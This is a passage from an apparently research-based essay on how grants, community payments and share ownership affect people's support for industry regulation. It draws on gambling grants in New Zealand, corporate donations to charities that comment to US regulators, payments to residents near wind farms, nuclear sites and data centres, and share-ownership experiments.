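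The campaign worked. In October 2025 the minister responsible, Brooke van Velden, announced that the duty would rise from 12% to 16%, with the extra 4% reserved for communities. She said in *Online Casino Gambling To Fund Local Sports And Community Groups* that the standards for preventing harm were "non-negotiable and unchanged". In New Zealand Legislation's *Online Casino Gambling Bill*, the committee's version also includes a new purpose, to "ensure that money from online casino gambling benefits the community".

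The new money should come to between $10 million and $20 million a year, according to Sport NZ's *Online Casino Gambling Bill* (2026). That is at most a twelfth of the 2019 machine grants. In 2019 about 26 cents of every dollar lost on the machines went to grants, whereas the licensed online casinos will pay 4 cents. Community groups will therefore lose money overall if more than about 16% of the online revenue would otherwise have been lost on pub machines. For example, if the casinos take in $400 million a year, communities will get $16 million, but machine grants will fall by the same amount if $62 million of that revenue is diverted from the machines. Van Velden admitted that the effect on machine grants was uncertain and promised a review after two years.

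Parliament passed the bill in April 2026, and it came into force on 1 May (Russell McVeagh, *All bets are on*). The Lottery Grants Board will distribute the community money from January 2027 (Evans, *New Zealand iGaming could generate $20m for community funding per new policy*, 2026). By November the regulator had chosen 11 applicants for the next round of licensing (Gaming Intelligence, *GI State of Play*, 2026). At the end of that month it named ten online casinos that could keep operating after 1 December while it assessed their applications, but had not yet licensed any of them (*New Zealand Lists 10 Online Casinos Staying After December 1 Deadline*, 2026).

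The bill both regulated a gambling market and opened it to licensed companies and their advertising, so someone could oppose it for being too loose or too strict. The sports bodies opposed it for a different reason, which was to defend the grants they received from one kind of gambling against competition from another. Their guidance pack did not ask for weaker protection for gamblers, so this should not be counted as a case of recipients opposing regulation.

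The outcome does give sports clubs a new financial interest, though, because from 2027 they may receive money from online casinos as well as pub machines. If a later government proposes to ban casino advertising, researchers could compare the clubs' response with what the clubs wrote in 2025, before they had received any casino money.

### The case against taking the money

The addiction researcher Peter Adams has argued for years that gambling grants compromise the organisations that accept them. Francis and Livingstone, in *Gambling's community contributions*, summarise his argument that recipients may be reluctant to raise questions about the harm gambling does because they want future grants. This can happen without any threat from the funder. On this view, grants also help the industry by making it look as if it has compensated for its harm, even if no recipient ever lobbies.

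The evidence Francis and Livingstone cite comes mostly from interviews and observation. The leaders of two New Zealand charities struggled with the ethics of taking gambling money but decided they could use it to repair some of the damage gambling causes. Teachers and pupils at New Zealand schools with gambling-funded programmes acknowledged the harm but thought their cause was worthy enough to justify taking the money. In Finland, where the state owns the gambling operator, recipients had come to rely on the revenue and badly misjudged the harm.

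These studies make Adams's account believable, but they can't rule out selection, since leaders who think gambling is fairly harmless will be more willing to apply for a grant. Interviews with similar charities that applied and were turned down would help test for this. Finding reasons to accept a grant is also very different from opposing a limit on gambling, since a charity that wants to repair the damage gambling does could consistently want less gambling.

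Marionneau and Nikkinen's *Stakeholder interests in gambling revenue* (2020) examines whether these interests are an obstacle to public health measures. The University of Helsinki's *Profits from Pain* argues that an "ecosystem" of sports clubs, media companies and others that receive gambling revenue can make it impossible to shift policy towards preventing harm. The New Zealand case supports only part of that claim. Recipients there had enough influence to change a bill within months, but they used it to secure money for themselves, and according to the minister the harm rules stayed the same.

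The grants haven't won over much of the New Zealand public either. Marriott reports that 46.2% of people think gambling does more harm than good, despite the money it returns to the community. She thinks the grants have made gambling more acceptable. That may be true, but the survey doesn't show how many people would object without them.

An industry may also be able to gain a charitable reputation quite cheaply. In the Australian state of Victoria, clubs with gaming machines pay less tax if they put at least 8.33% of their net gambling revenue towards community purposes. Francis and Livingstone found that in three years of the clubs' reports, 82% of the claims were for operating expenses such as wages and maintenance, and 4.5% were for charitable and philanthropic purposes. If few outside organisations receive much money, the arrangement can still improve the clubs' image, but it won't give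 many organisations a reason to lobby for them.

### Charities' comments to American regulators

The best quantitative evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments on it before making it final. These comments are a dated record of what companies and charities told regulators. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matches comments submitted from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by large companies' foundations. The data cover 892 companies and about 11,000 charities that had commented at least once. About 213,000 organisations had received a grant from one of these foundations, so only about 5% of recipients ever commented on a federal rule.

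Selection is a problem here too, because a drug company is likely to fund medical charities, and both will comment on health rules whether or not money passes between them. Bertrand and colleagues therefore tested whether the same company and charity were more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a donation or the year after it than in other years.

A company and a charity were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had recently donated to the charity. On average, a given pair commented on the same rule in 0.175% of years. A recent donation was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76% of that average. In the strictest analysis, which also accounted for how active each company and each charity was in each year, the increase was 0.080 points, or 46%. Donations made the year after the comments had no such association in that analysis, which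 makes it less likely that the pattern merely reflects a long-standing relationship between the two or a reward for comments already made.

The 76% increase is relative to the average for every possible pair of company and charity, and most companies never gave anything to most of the charities. Pairs with a recent donation commented on the same rule much more often, though still in only about 1.3% of years, judging by the study's simplest comparison. If the donation accounts for 0.133 percentage points of that, the rate would have been about 1.2% without it. For charities that received money, the increase is therefore closer to 11%, or about 6% in the strictest version of the analysis.

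A charity and a company can comment on the same rule without agreeing about it, so Bertrand and colleagues used software to measure how similar the wording of their comments was. After a donation, a charity's comments were closer to the company's than that charity's usually were, but only by 6% of a standard deviation, and the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. They also checked whether the two sets of comments were similarly negative in tone, and found no systematic link with donations. They take this as evidence that funded charities were not using the company's vocabulary to argue against it. But it also means that the comments did not become more similar in tone after a donation, which one might expect to happen if the money had bought agreement.

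The donations may nevertheless have helped the companies. When a charity that a company had recently funded also commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion of the rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters also mentioned the company about a third more often. These results did not change when Bertrand and colleagues accounted for the company's spending on lobbying the agency. They could not observe everything else the company did to influence the agency, such as holding private meetings, so some of the difference may have other causes.

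Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. Charities may change what they tell regulators in return for money, or companies may seek out charities that already agree with them on a rule and give them the means to say so. In the second case nobody has changed their mind, but regulators can still be misled. If ten charities are evenly split on a rule and a company pays for the five on its side to write in, the agency hears from those five and perhaps one or two of the others. Unless the agency knows about the donations, it will overestimate the company's independent support.

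### Soft drinks, tobacco and coal

Individual cases can show motives that statistics can't, though journalists and campaigners tend to uncover the most damaging cases. Bertrand and colleagues collected several, including that of Save the Children, an international charity that had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in places such as Philadelphia, Mississippi and New Mexico. It received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009 and dropped the campaign in 2010. The timing is suspicious, but it does not establish why the charity stopped. The case also concerns a tax rather than a restriction.

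When New York City tried to ban large sugary drinks, the Hispanic Federation and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed briefs against the ban. Both groups had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. They argued that the ban would fall hardest on ethnic and racial minorities, and the judge cited their briefs when he struck it down. Perhaps they would have objected without the money, since groups that represent minorities have their own reasons to worry about a rule that treats some shops and customers differently from others.

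The evidence of influence is clearer for the NAACP's Florida conference, which received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power and Light. In 2014, when the company wanted weaker energy-efficiency goals, the conference sent state regulators comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The organisation's director later said that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the company's position. This admission is better evidence of influence than the donation or the copied text, either of which could also occur between allies who agreed from the start.

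Other recipients have supported restrictions or criticised their funders anyway. The NAACP's St. Louis branch had often received money from the coal company Peabody, but spoke against fossil fuel interests in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked about a missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". The national office of the Young Women's Christian Association also lost its funding from Philip Morris after signing a public letter that criticised tobacco marketing.

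These two organisations were not silenced, but cases like theirs can mislead anyone who looks only at current recipients. Suppose a company funds 100 charities, half of which support a new rule, and then drops 25 of the supporters. Among the remaining 75, support for the rule is 33% instead of 50%, although no charity has changed its position. A survey taken after the cuts would make the company's money look more persuasive than it was. The remaining charities may also have learned that critics can lose their funding.

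Organisations are freer to criticise an industry when their funders cannot easily drop them. PGF Group, one of the organisations behind the New Zealand white paper, treats problem gamblers and is funded by a compulsory levy on gambling. It campaigns against community groups' dependence on money from gambling machines, even though gambling losses pay for its own work. No casino or pub can cancel the levy because of something PGF Group has said. But people who set up a service for problem gamblers were probably critical of gambling already, so the levy is probably not the only reason for their independence.

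Siding with a funder can also harm a charity. GLAAD, an American gay and lesbian advocacy group, endorsed a merger between the telephone companies AT&T and T-Mobile without telling the regulator that GLAAD had received money from AT&T. When the press reported the connection, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. Such a scandal may do more harm to a charity that depends on public trust than losing a grant would.

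Grants from AI companies need to be judged by the same standards. If a charity accepts one and then opposes a law requiring safety tests, the grant alone isn't evidence that the company influenced it. Researchers would have to compare what the charity said before and after the grant. They would also need to know who had been paid, which is hard to find out. Bertrand and colleagues could trace donations from companies' foundations, but not direct donations from companies or large gifts from their executives. Charities could make this much easier by naming their relevant funders whenever they comment on a bill.

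## Payments to communities that host a project

Companies that build wind farms, power lines and data centres often offer money to nearby residents. They usually make the offer before officials approve the project, while residents can still try to stop it, so they are seeking consent more openly than a company that gives a grant to a charity. The effects of these payments are also easier to study, because researchers can describe the same project to randomly chosen groups, mention a payment to only some of them, and compare the answers. This removes most of the problem of selection.

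Nearly all of this research measures whether people would accept one project near their homes, so, like the votes on legalising gambling, it is only indirect evidence about support for regulating an industry.

### Agreements, funds and compensation

Developers and journalists often use the same words for different arrangements. These arrangements differ most importantly in who sets the terms, whether the promise is binding, and whether residents have to consent before they get the money.

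| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | Does the promise bind? | Does payment depend on consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community benefit agreement | The developer and a council or local groups | Yes, as a contract | Usually, since the community offers support in return |
| Voluntary benefit fund | Mainly the developer | Not unless a contract says so | Not formally, but the developer pays only if it can build |
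| Compensation required by law | Legislators or regulators | Yes | No |

In a typical American community benefit agreement, the community's signatories trade "public and political support" for a list of benefits (Kreider, Brush and colleagues, *Winds of fortune?*, 2025). British wind developers more often pay into a voluntary fund that a local organisation manages. Some have promised at least £5,000 for each megawatt of onshore capacity (Walker, Russel and Kurz, *Community benefits or community bribes?*, 2017). German law requires compensation for building works that spoil the landscape, and the community must spend it on nature conservation.

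Some arrangements fit more than one row. Queensland now requires wind and solar developers to sign community benefit agreements, according to pv magazine Australia, so the law there requires them to negotiate. Researchers also tend to use "compensation" for money that residents would get only if they accepted the project.

Developers choose where to pay, which makes real projects hard to compare. Kreider and colleagues found that just under a third of 1,047 American wind projects came with some voluntary benefit. These benefits were more common where residents had more education and the community had more capacity to make decisions. Such places may also be better at organising opposition, which would give them more bargaining power.

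If developers pay most where opposition is strongest, payments can look harmful even when they help. Suppose 60% of residents support an ordinary project, 40% support a controversial one, and a payment adds 10 points. A developer who pays only at the controversial site will have 50% support there, 10 points less than at the ordinary site, where it paid nothing. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning payments at random.

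### Does an offer win people over?

Knauf (2022), in *Can't buy me acceptance?*, asked 811 Germans about imaginary wind projects near their homes. The survey was a *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between options that differ in several features, and the researcher works out how much each feature affects their choices. The features included cheaper electricity, payments to the municipality and payments for social purposes.

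Each of these benefits raised acceptance most among people who already favoured local wind projects, less among the large group without strong preferences, and hardly at all among the small group of opponents. Developers would therefore spend much of the money on people who needed little persuading.

A payment that sways only people without strong views could still decide a vote. In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 35 support a project, 20 oppose it and 45 don't feel strongly. If a payment raises the number of yes votes in that last group from 14 to 20, the project's total rises from 49 to 55, a majority. The 20 opponents would remain opposed, though, and they are the most likely to speak at hearings or go to court.

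People may support a project less once someone calls the payments a bribe. Walker and two other colleagues had earlier tested this with 311 people in Exmouth, on England's south coast. One group read about a possible offshore wind farm, a second also read about the benefits the community would probably receive, and a third read all of this as well as the views of critics who regarded the benefits as bribes. Support was highest among people who read about the benefits without the criticism, and lower among those who read both.

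Walker and colleagues then looked for a remedy. They delivered questionnaires to 1,750 households in nearby Torbay and got 229 usable replies. Six randomly chosen groups read about the benefits of an imaginary wind farm and the accusation of bribery. Three of these groups read that developers paid to comply with government policy, and the other three read that developers paid voluntarily. A control group read only about the wind farm.

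Support was 0.63 points higher among people who thought the payments were a policy requirement than among those who thought they were voluntary. Judging by the published standard errors, this difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but useful. Support was no higher with voluntary payments than when money was not mentioned.

People who read that the payment was legally required were more likely to think that the wind farm would benefit them personally, and this belief accounted for much of the difference in support. Perceptions of bribery did not account for it, although a legal duty might be expected to make the payment look less like a bribe. Walker and colleagues suggest that residents may doubt that a company would volunteer a good deal or keep its promise. If so, a binding agreement could reassure residents as well as a law could, because their concern is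 whether they will be paid.

They also tested whether what a developer says about its motives affects support. In some groups the developer admitted that people would see the money as a bribe, and in others it denied this and said it wanted to be a good neighbour. Neither statement reliably changed support. Average support was lowest in the group that read about voluntary payments and the developer's denial, which is roughly what British residents usually hear, but with about 33 people in each group, this may be chance. Only 13% of the households replied, so the averages may not represent Torbay, although random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair.

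### Paying households or paying the community

The largest of these experiments found that offering money did not increase support. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, asked 6,568 German households to vote in an imaginary referendum on new overhead lines in their neighbourhood. Everyone read that Germany needed the lines for its move to renewable energy. One group read nothing about payments. Another read that the community would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year for each household, to spend on nature and the landscape. The rest read that their own household would receive one of those sums.

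| Offer | Share voting for the power line |
|---|---|
| None | 66.8% |
| To the community, all amounts | 65.5% |
| To the household, €100 | 62.0% |
| To the household, €250 | 61.4% |
| To the household, €500 | 64.4% |

Money for the community did not reliably change support. Offering households €100 or €250 lowered support by about five points. The €500 offer lowered it slightly less, but results for the three household groups were close enough that the amount may not have mattered.

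The drop in support is less certain than the sample size suggests. When Simora and colleagues excluded people in cities, who are unlikely ever to get a power line overhead, they no longer found an effect. It is safer to conclude that the money failed to raise support, and even that is a poor result for a company planning to spend €500 per household every year.

The difference in method may partly explain why money helped in Knauf's survey but not in the power-line experiment. In a conjoint survey people compare offers, and a project with cheap electricity looks better than the same project without it. In the power-line experiment each person saw only one offer, which is closer to what happens when a developer writes to residents. The benefits also differed, since nobody in the power-line experiment was offered cheaper electricity. Nationality does not explain the disagreement, because both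 samples were German, but it may matter in other comparisons. Simora and colleagues cite a European study in which payments to communities slightly raised acceptance in most countries but lowered it in Germany.

### Motivation crowding-out

The best-known case of compensation reducing acceptance comes from Switzerland, where the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site. In a survey of 305 people, 50.8% were willing when the question didn't mention money, and 24.6% when it included compensation. In another survey, of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the size of the offer made no difference.

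Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed the drop to *motivation crowding-out*, in which a payment weakens the motives people already had for doing something. A resident might accept nuclear waste because it has to go somewhere and she thinks her village should do its share. Once the government offers her money, she considers whether the amount is enough and gives little weight to doing her share.

Simora and colleagues set out the theory as an equation. In simplified form, a resident supports the project if

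b − e + r + m(r) > 0,

where b is what she gains from the project itself, e is the harm she expects, r is the payment, and m(r) is the value she puts on doing her duty, which may fall as the payment rises. Standard economics leaves m out or treats it as fixed, so a higher payment always increases support. If m falls by more than a franc for each extra franc of payment, support drops.

Suppose a villager expects a waste site to bring her no financial benefit and 3,000 francs' worth of harm, but values doing her duty at 3,500 francs. Without payment she supports the site, because her sense of duty outweighs the harm by 500 francs. The government then offers her 2,000 francs, and the value she places on doing her duty falls to 500. Together these are worth 2,500 francs, less than the expected harm, so she votes no. An offer above 2,500 francs would regain her support if her sense of duty fell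 no further. On this theory, small payments can reduce support for a site, but a large enough payment should restore it.

One objection is that a resident offered thousands of francs may conclude that the project is more dangerous than she thought. In the equation, the payment would then raise e without changing m. Bolle, an economist, contrasts crowding-out with a model of this kind by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people take a higher price as a sign of a worse deal. The two explanations call for different remedies. Independent evidence about safety might reassure a resident who took the money as a warning, but would do little for one who felt that the money had weakened her sense of duty.

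In the power-line experiment, 37% of the people who were offered money and voted no said they took the offer as a negative signal, and only 10% said it was too low. The share who saw a negative signal was almost the same whether the money would go to households or to the community, but only household payments lowered support. Fear of a hidden danger therefore does not easily explain why the two offers had different effects. Crowding-out explains it better, because the community payment was for the landscape and gave no one a private reason to vote yes. This evidence is weak because people are not always good at explaining their own votes.

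A more basic objection is that all these answers were hypothetical. People can turn down an imaginary 2,000 francs to show that they cannot be bought, without giving up any money, and some of them might accept a real payment. Simora and colleagues tried to allow for this by dropping everyone who was unsure how they would really vote, and the negative effect of the smaller household offers remained. But this check doesn't remove people who are sure how they would vote and are wrong.

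Other research on nuclear waste does not show a drop in support as large as the Swiss one. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain. Yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Willingness to accept the site depended on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to run it safely, and payments to current residents address neither concern.

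Crowding-out also depends on people feeling a duty to host the project before they are offered money. About half of the Swiss residents in the first survey were willing to accept nuclear waste without payment, and German voters had read that the power lines would help replace fossil fuels. Few people are likely to feel a duty to host a shopping centre or a casino, so payments for those should cause less crowding-out.

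### When is a benefit a bribe?

Critics in Scotland, Denmark, Colombia, Taiwan and elsewhere have called these payments bribes. Most researchers have studied why people call them that, but Breakey, Bossi and colleagues asked in *Benefits or bribes?* (2025) when the critics are right.

In law, a bribe gets an official to break a legal duty, usually in secret. Payments to a host community are public and legal, so they are not bribes in that sense. People also use the word for harmless inducements, such as a parent giving a child biscuits to tidy a bedroom. Breakey and colleagues use a definition between these two, in which a benefit is a bribe if it influences someone, or is meant to influence them, to violate a moral duty that comes with their role.

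The argument then depends on whether ordinary residents have such a duty. Breakey and colleagues think that residents ought to weigh the public drawbacks and benefits of a big local project before they vote, protest or write to the council, and that they may also have a duty to look after the local environment. If a new football field from the developer leads them to ignore a threat to a river, the developer has induced them to neglect that duty, even if it meant well.

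Residents can reasonably take the money into account. A project that harms its neighbours and pays them nothing is unfair, which is a good reason to reject it. Breakey and colleagues quote a resident who objected to a wind farm but asked about the company's offer, "why should that not be recognised as a good thing?" Communities also routinely weigh jobs and tax revenue, generally without being called corrupt.

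Payments should influence residents' decisions, but not so much that residents disregard everything else. Breakey and colleagues accept that there is no exact point at which this happens. More residents will be swayed in this way as a payment grows and public discussion of the harms shrinks.

This makes the definition hard to apply to a particular offer. The same $10,000 might be fair compensation for a family that loses its view and a bribe to one that would otherwise have worried about the village's water. The definition also sets a high standard for voters. Many people vote for lower taxes without weighing the public interest, and few would say that the politicians who promised the cuts bribed them. Breakey and colleagues reply that self-interest is more of a problem in local decisions. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a person gains very little by voting selfishly,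 but a few determined neighbours can stop or save a wind farm.

They recommend that developers compensate people who suffer real harm before sharing money more widely, keep private gains small, give residents a proper say and be open about the terms. In pv magazine Australia, Breakey and two colleagues advise against large upfront payments and prefer benefits in kind, such as sports fields.

The most ethical way to pay communities may not be the most persuasive. In Torbay, a belief in personal benefit accounted for much of the extra support, which suggests that developers who keep private gains small will win over fewer people. But in Exmouth, support rose because people thought the community would gain, and in Germany, private payments for power lines did worse than shared ones.

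### Data centres

The large data centres that AI companies need have become some of the most contested projects in the United States. Late in 2025, national polls still found broadly neutral attitudes to data centres, according to *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025). In one poll, respondents chose tax revenue and jobs as the most attractive benefits.

Voters were much less neutral a year later, in November 2026, when more than 40 places held local votes on data centres and only one went in the data centres' favour (Teale, 2026, *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*). Voters in ten states backed restrictions (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). They were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also mentions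 anger over pollution. Ohio was the centre of the movement (Gearino, 2026, *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*).

Campaigners tend to force votes where a project is already unpopular, so these results exaggerate the change in national opinion. Even so, losing all but one of more than 40 votes is a very bad result.

Some developers have tried paying residents directly. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, NorthPoint was developing a data centre linked to Amazon and proposed to give residents $10,000 each. Residents compared the offer to a bribe, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). The offer was about ten times Alaska's dividend for 2026, although Alaskans receive a dividend every year.

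On October 21, President Trump urged companies to make data centres popular by paying a "dividend" to communities or their residents. A think tank, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, had already promoted a version modelled on Alaska's dividend. Trump's party then lost badly in elections in which Democrats had attacked data centres. The losses are weak evidence about whether payments work, because Trump made his suggestion less than two weeks before the vote and hardly anyone could have received a cheque by then.

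In October 2026, Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters whether they would accept a data centre near them in exchange for a one-off cash payment, and how much they would want. Most said that no amount would be enough. Among those who would take the money, the median price was around $10,000. An offer of that size would therefore satisfy about half of that minority, or roughly a quarter of voters, and perhaps somewhat more if many people named exactly $10,000. The average price was $146,000, but only because some people entered $999,999, the highest figure the survey allowed.

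As in the Swiss survey, the money was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by refusing it. The poll also had no comparison group of voters who were asked about accepting a data centre without payment, so it can't show whether the offer of cash raised support, lowered it or had no effect.

Expected harm is a simpler explanation for the refusals than crowding-out. A household that expects a data centre to add $600 a year to its electricity bill for 20 years would expect to lose $12,000, more than NorthPoint offered, before counting any noise or pollution. People who distrust the developer may also doubt that its estimates of the harm are honest. Crowding-out is probably not the main reason, because a data centre that serves a distant technology company gives residents less reason to feel a sense of duty than a national waste site does, although some may think their country needs to lead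 in AI.

Instead of taking cash, a town can sign a community benefit agreement that deals with the harm itself, for example by making the developer pay for new power lines. These agreements are still quite new in the data centre industry. *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) contains what it describes as the first analysis of signed data centre agreements, covering eight of them. The elections could lead to more agreements. *Voters’ data center backlash puts cities in the spotlight, experts say* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that local officials may now demand more from developers on infrastructure, utilities and community impacts. In *Can communities and data centers find common ground?* (Marketplace, 2026), Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, discusses how communities are using such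 agreements.

So far there is little sign that payments or agreements have eased opposition to data centres nationally. It is harder to say whether they have done so in particular towns. Researchers could compare votes in places where a developer had signed an agreement with votes in similar places without one, but they would need to measure opinion before the offer.

Supporters of data centres do not seem to talk much about payments to neighbours. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), an analysis of posts on the discussion site Reddit, found that the benefits they mentioned were either very large, such as investment in a whole state, or very small, such as nearby computers heating a swimming pool in Devon and a couple's house in Essex. Only nine posts dealt with these benefits, so the evidence is weak, but people may find a lower heating bill easier to appreciate than extra money in the county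 budget.

### From one project to the whole industry

The votes on restricting data centres were about land, power and water. A voter who blocks a data centre because of electricity prices, or welcomes one for the tax revenue, has not expressed a view on whether AI companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

Few studies measure people's views of both a nearby project and the industry behind it, but *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) comes close. In its randomised experiment, the prospect of a nearby waste repository made people less willing to accept nuclear power in general. Bonev and colleagues interpret this partly as free-riding, because some people were happy to use nuclear electricity as long as others lived with the waste. Financial incentives reduced the free-riding. This suggests that a local payment can affect what people think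 of a whole industry, which the wind and power-line experiments did not test.

Support for a project among paid residents does not show that they want weaker rules. Someone might accept nuclear power only because the rules are strict. Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that money did not persuade Nevadans to accept a nuclear waste repository, recommended strict federal standards and local control over how the repository operated. If they are right, regulation can make people more willing to host a project, and a company that wants their consent has a reason to accept more regulation.

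The form of the payment also affects how much recipients would lose from later rules. British developers who pay £5,000 per megawatt of capacity would owe the neighbours of a 100-megawatt wind farm £500,000, regardless of how much electricity it generates. If a new rule stopped the turbines at night to protect bats, the company would sell less electricity, but the neighbours would lose nothing. They would lose the full amount only if a rule closed the wind farm and ended the payments.

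Recipients of a one-off payment have even less at stake after they are paid. Before officials approve a data centre, a resident who has been promised $10,000 could lose all of it to a moratorium on building, so her exposure to the moratorium is 1. Once she has the money, no later rule can take it away, so her exposure to every safety law is 0. A town that collects property tax from the data centre each year still has a reason to worry about rules that might close it. Of all forms of payment, upfront cash may therefore look the most like a bribe while giving recipients the least reason to defend the industry afterwards.

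Agreements can also keep communities quiet without changing anyone's mind, just as grants can keep charities quiet. Kreider and colleagues warn that a community may hold back concerns that arise later if it has to approve of a project, or at least not object to it, to receive benefits.

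## Owning shares in an industry

A shareholder is in almost the opposite position from a resident who has already received a one-off payment, because a share's price reflects the profits investors expect for years ahead.

Suppose a company will earn $10 a share every year and investors want a return of 5%. The share is worth $10 ÷ 0.05, or $200. Legislators then propose a safety rule that would cut profits by a tenth from the sixth year onwards, and investors give it an even chance of passing. Losing $1 a year from the sixth year is equivalent to losing $15.67 today, so the price immediately drops by half of that, $7.84, or about 4%. A royalty owner whose income fell on the same timetable would lose no income for five years. The shareholder can sell, but only at the lower price.

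The share price could also rise if the rule made a ruinous accident less likely. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its owners lose at most $50 billion, so they have too little financial reason to want protection against the worst accidents.

Who holds the shares also matters. People who own shares themselves can check the price and sell at any time, but when a government holds shares for the public, residents can't sell them and may never see the price. A fall in the price affects residents only through public budgets or a dividend, but it directly affects the government, which also writes the industry's rules.

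### Giving voters shares

Some American conservatives have long hoped that owning shares would turn people into Republicans, which is one reason they supported President George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Margalit and Shayo (2017), in *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, cite a survey in which 66% of investors and 46% of non-investors favoured a lower tax on investment gains.

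That gap could arise because people's politics affect whether they buy shares. In *Stock market aversion?* (2011), Kaustia and Torstila found that moderate left-wing voters in Finland were 17–20% less likely to own shares than moderate right-wing voters with similar incomes, wealth and education. To learn whether owning shares changes people's views, researchers have to assign the shares themselves.

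Before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (*Valuing Peace*, 2018) randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to receive shares, or vouchers to buy them, worth about $50 or $100. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies or stock indexes. For up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holdings each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys, which participants did not connect with the trading.

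In the control group, 24.8% voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians, and 35.8% for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of them. In the group offered assets, 30.9% voted left and 31.2% voted right. The sample had a larger share of swing voters than the electorate, and weighting it to correct for this reduces the left's gain from about six points to about four and leaves the right's loss at about five.

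Self-interest probably doesn't explain this result, even though moves towards peace tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices. About a third of the investors had to cash out before the election, and their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held shares. Doubling the stake made no reliable difference. Investors became more optimistic about what a peace agreement would do for Israel's economy, especially if they were new to trading, but not about what it would do for their own finances. Jha and Shayo conclude that people learned about the economic risks of conflict by following the market. The effect on how people intended to vote was still there a year later.

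The researchers did not ask participants about regulating the banks and telephone companies whose shares they held. The closest questions came in July, after everyone had cashed out. These included whether the government should own industries and whether it should cut the tax on gains from shares. The investors' answers to both were about the same as the control group's.

In 2016 Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment in England, which they published in 2021 as *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*. They gave 1,560 people £50 each to invest over six weeks in three companies, one in technology, one in cars and one in wine and spirits. Another 311 people traded the same kinds of shares with pretend money, and 312 invested real money in the ratings of American baseball teams. A control group of 520 did not invest.

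People who traded real shares moved to the right on questions about fairness, inequality and luck, by 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved to the right on an index called "market regulation", by 17–21% of that gap, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Despite the index's name, three of its four questions were about taxes and tax avoidance. The fourth was about limiting pay in the financial sector, which is a restriction, but not on the companies participants owned.

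Learning again seems a better explanation than self-interest, because whether people's investments gained or lost money made little difference to their views. In VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, Margalit and Shayo report that trading made people more confident that ordinary people could invest successfully, and that the shift in values largely lasted a year. Real money had a larger effect than pretend money, perhaps because people paid more attention, but the pretend-money group was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

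The clearest effect on policy views was on pensions. After the experiment, 31.7% of the investors, compared with 24.2% of the control group, wanted to let people put some of their National Insurance contributions into the stock market. About a third of each group had supported this before the Brexit referendum unsettled the markets. Trading therefore seems to have preserved the investors' confidence in shares while others lost theirs.

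Neither experiment provides much evidence about people with large savings in one company. A rule that cut the value of a £50 portfolio by a tenth would cost its owner £5. Sears and Funk's exception for large, clear stakes might well apply to someone who could lose £5,000.

A better test would give some people shares in a drinks company and others shares in a car company, then ask everyone about limits on alcohol advertising and about compulsory car safety tests. If owning shares makes people protective of a company, each group should be more lenient towards its own industry. If trading only makes people friendlier to markets, both groups should become more lenient towards both industries.

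### Finland's telephone companies

The stakes were larger in Finland, where three customer-owned telephone companies were listed on the stock market in 1998 and 1999. They had more than 400,000 owners, about 120,000 of whom had never held listed shares. Each membership certificate became shares worth between €262 and €3,088, depending on the company. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) compared voting in the areas these companies served with voting elsewhere, before and after the listings.

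The later journal version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* reports that the right-of-centre share of the vote rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points as a result. The areas were richer and more urban than the rest of the country, so Kaustia and colleagues also matched them with similar places that had been voting in similar ways.

Self-interest is again an unlikely explanation. The customers already owned the companies, so they had no new property to protect. They lost a discount on their phone bills, worth about €60 a year at the largest company, and that money became taxable profit. At a tax rate of 26%, this cost each of them €15.60 a year, which is a weak reason to change parties. Kaustia and colleagues think that people began to see themselves as investors and paid more attention to the economy. But they reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others, and did not ask the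 new shareholders what had changed.

People in this study received shares in one company, but the study measured only how their areas voted in parliamentary elections. People may vote for a right-of-centre party because of their views on income tax, so the results do not show whether the new shareholders opposed stricter rules for telephone companies.

### When the state is both owner and regulator

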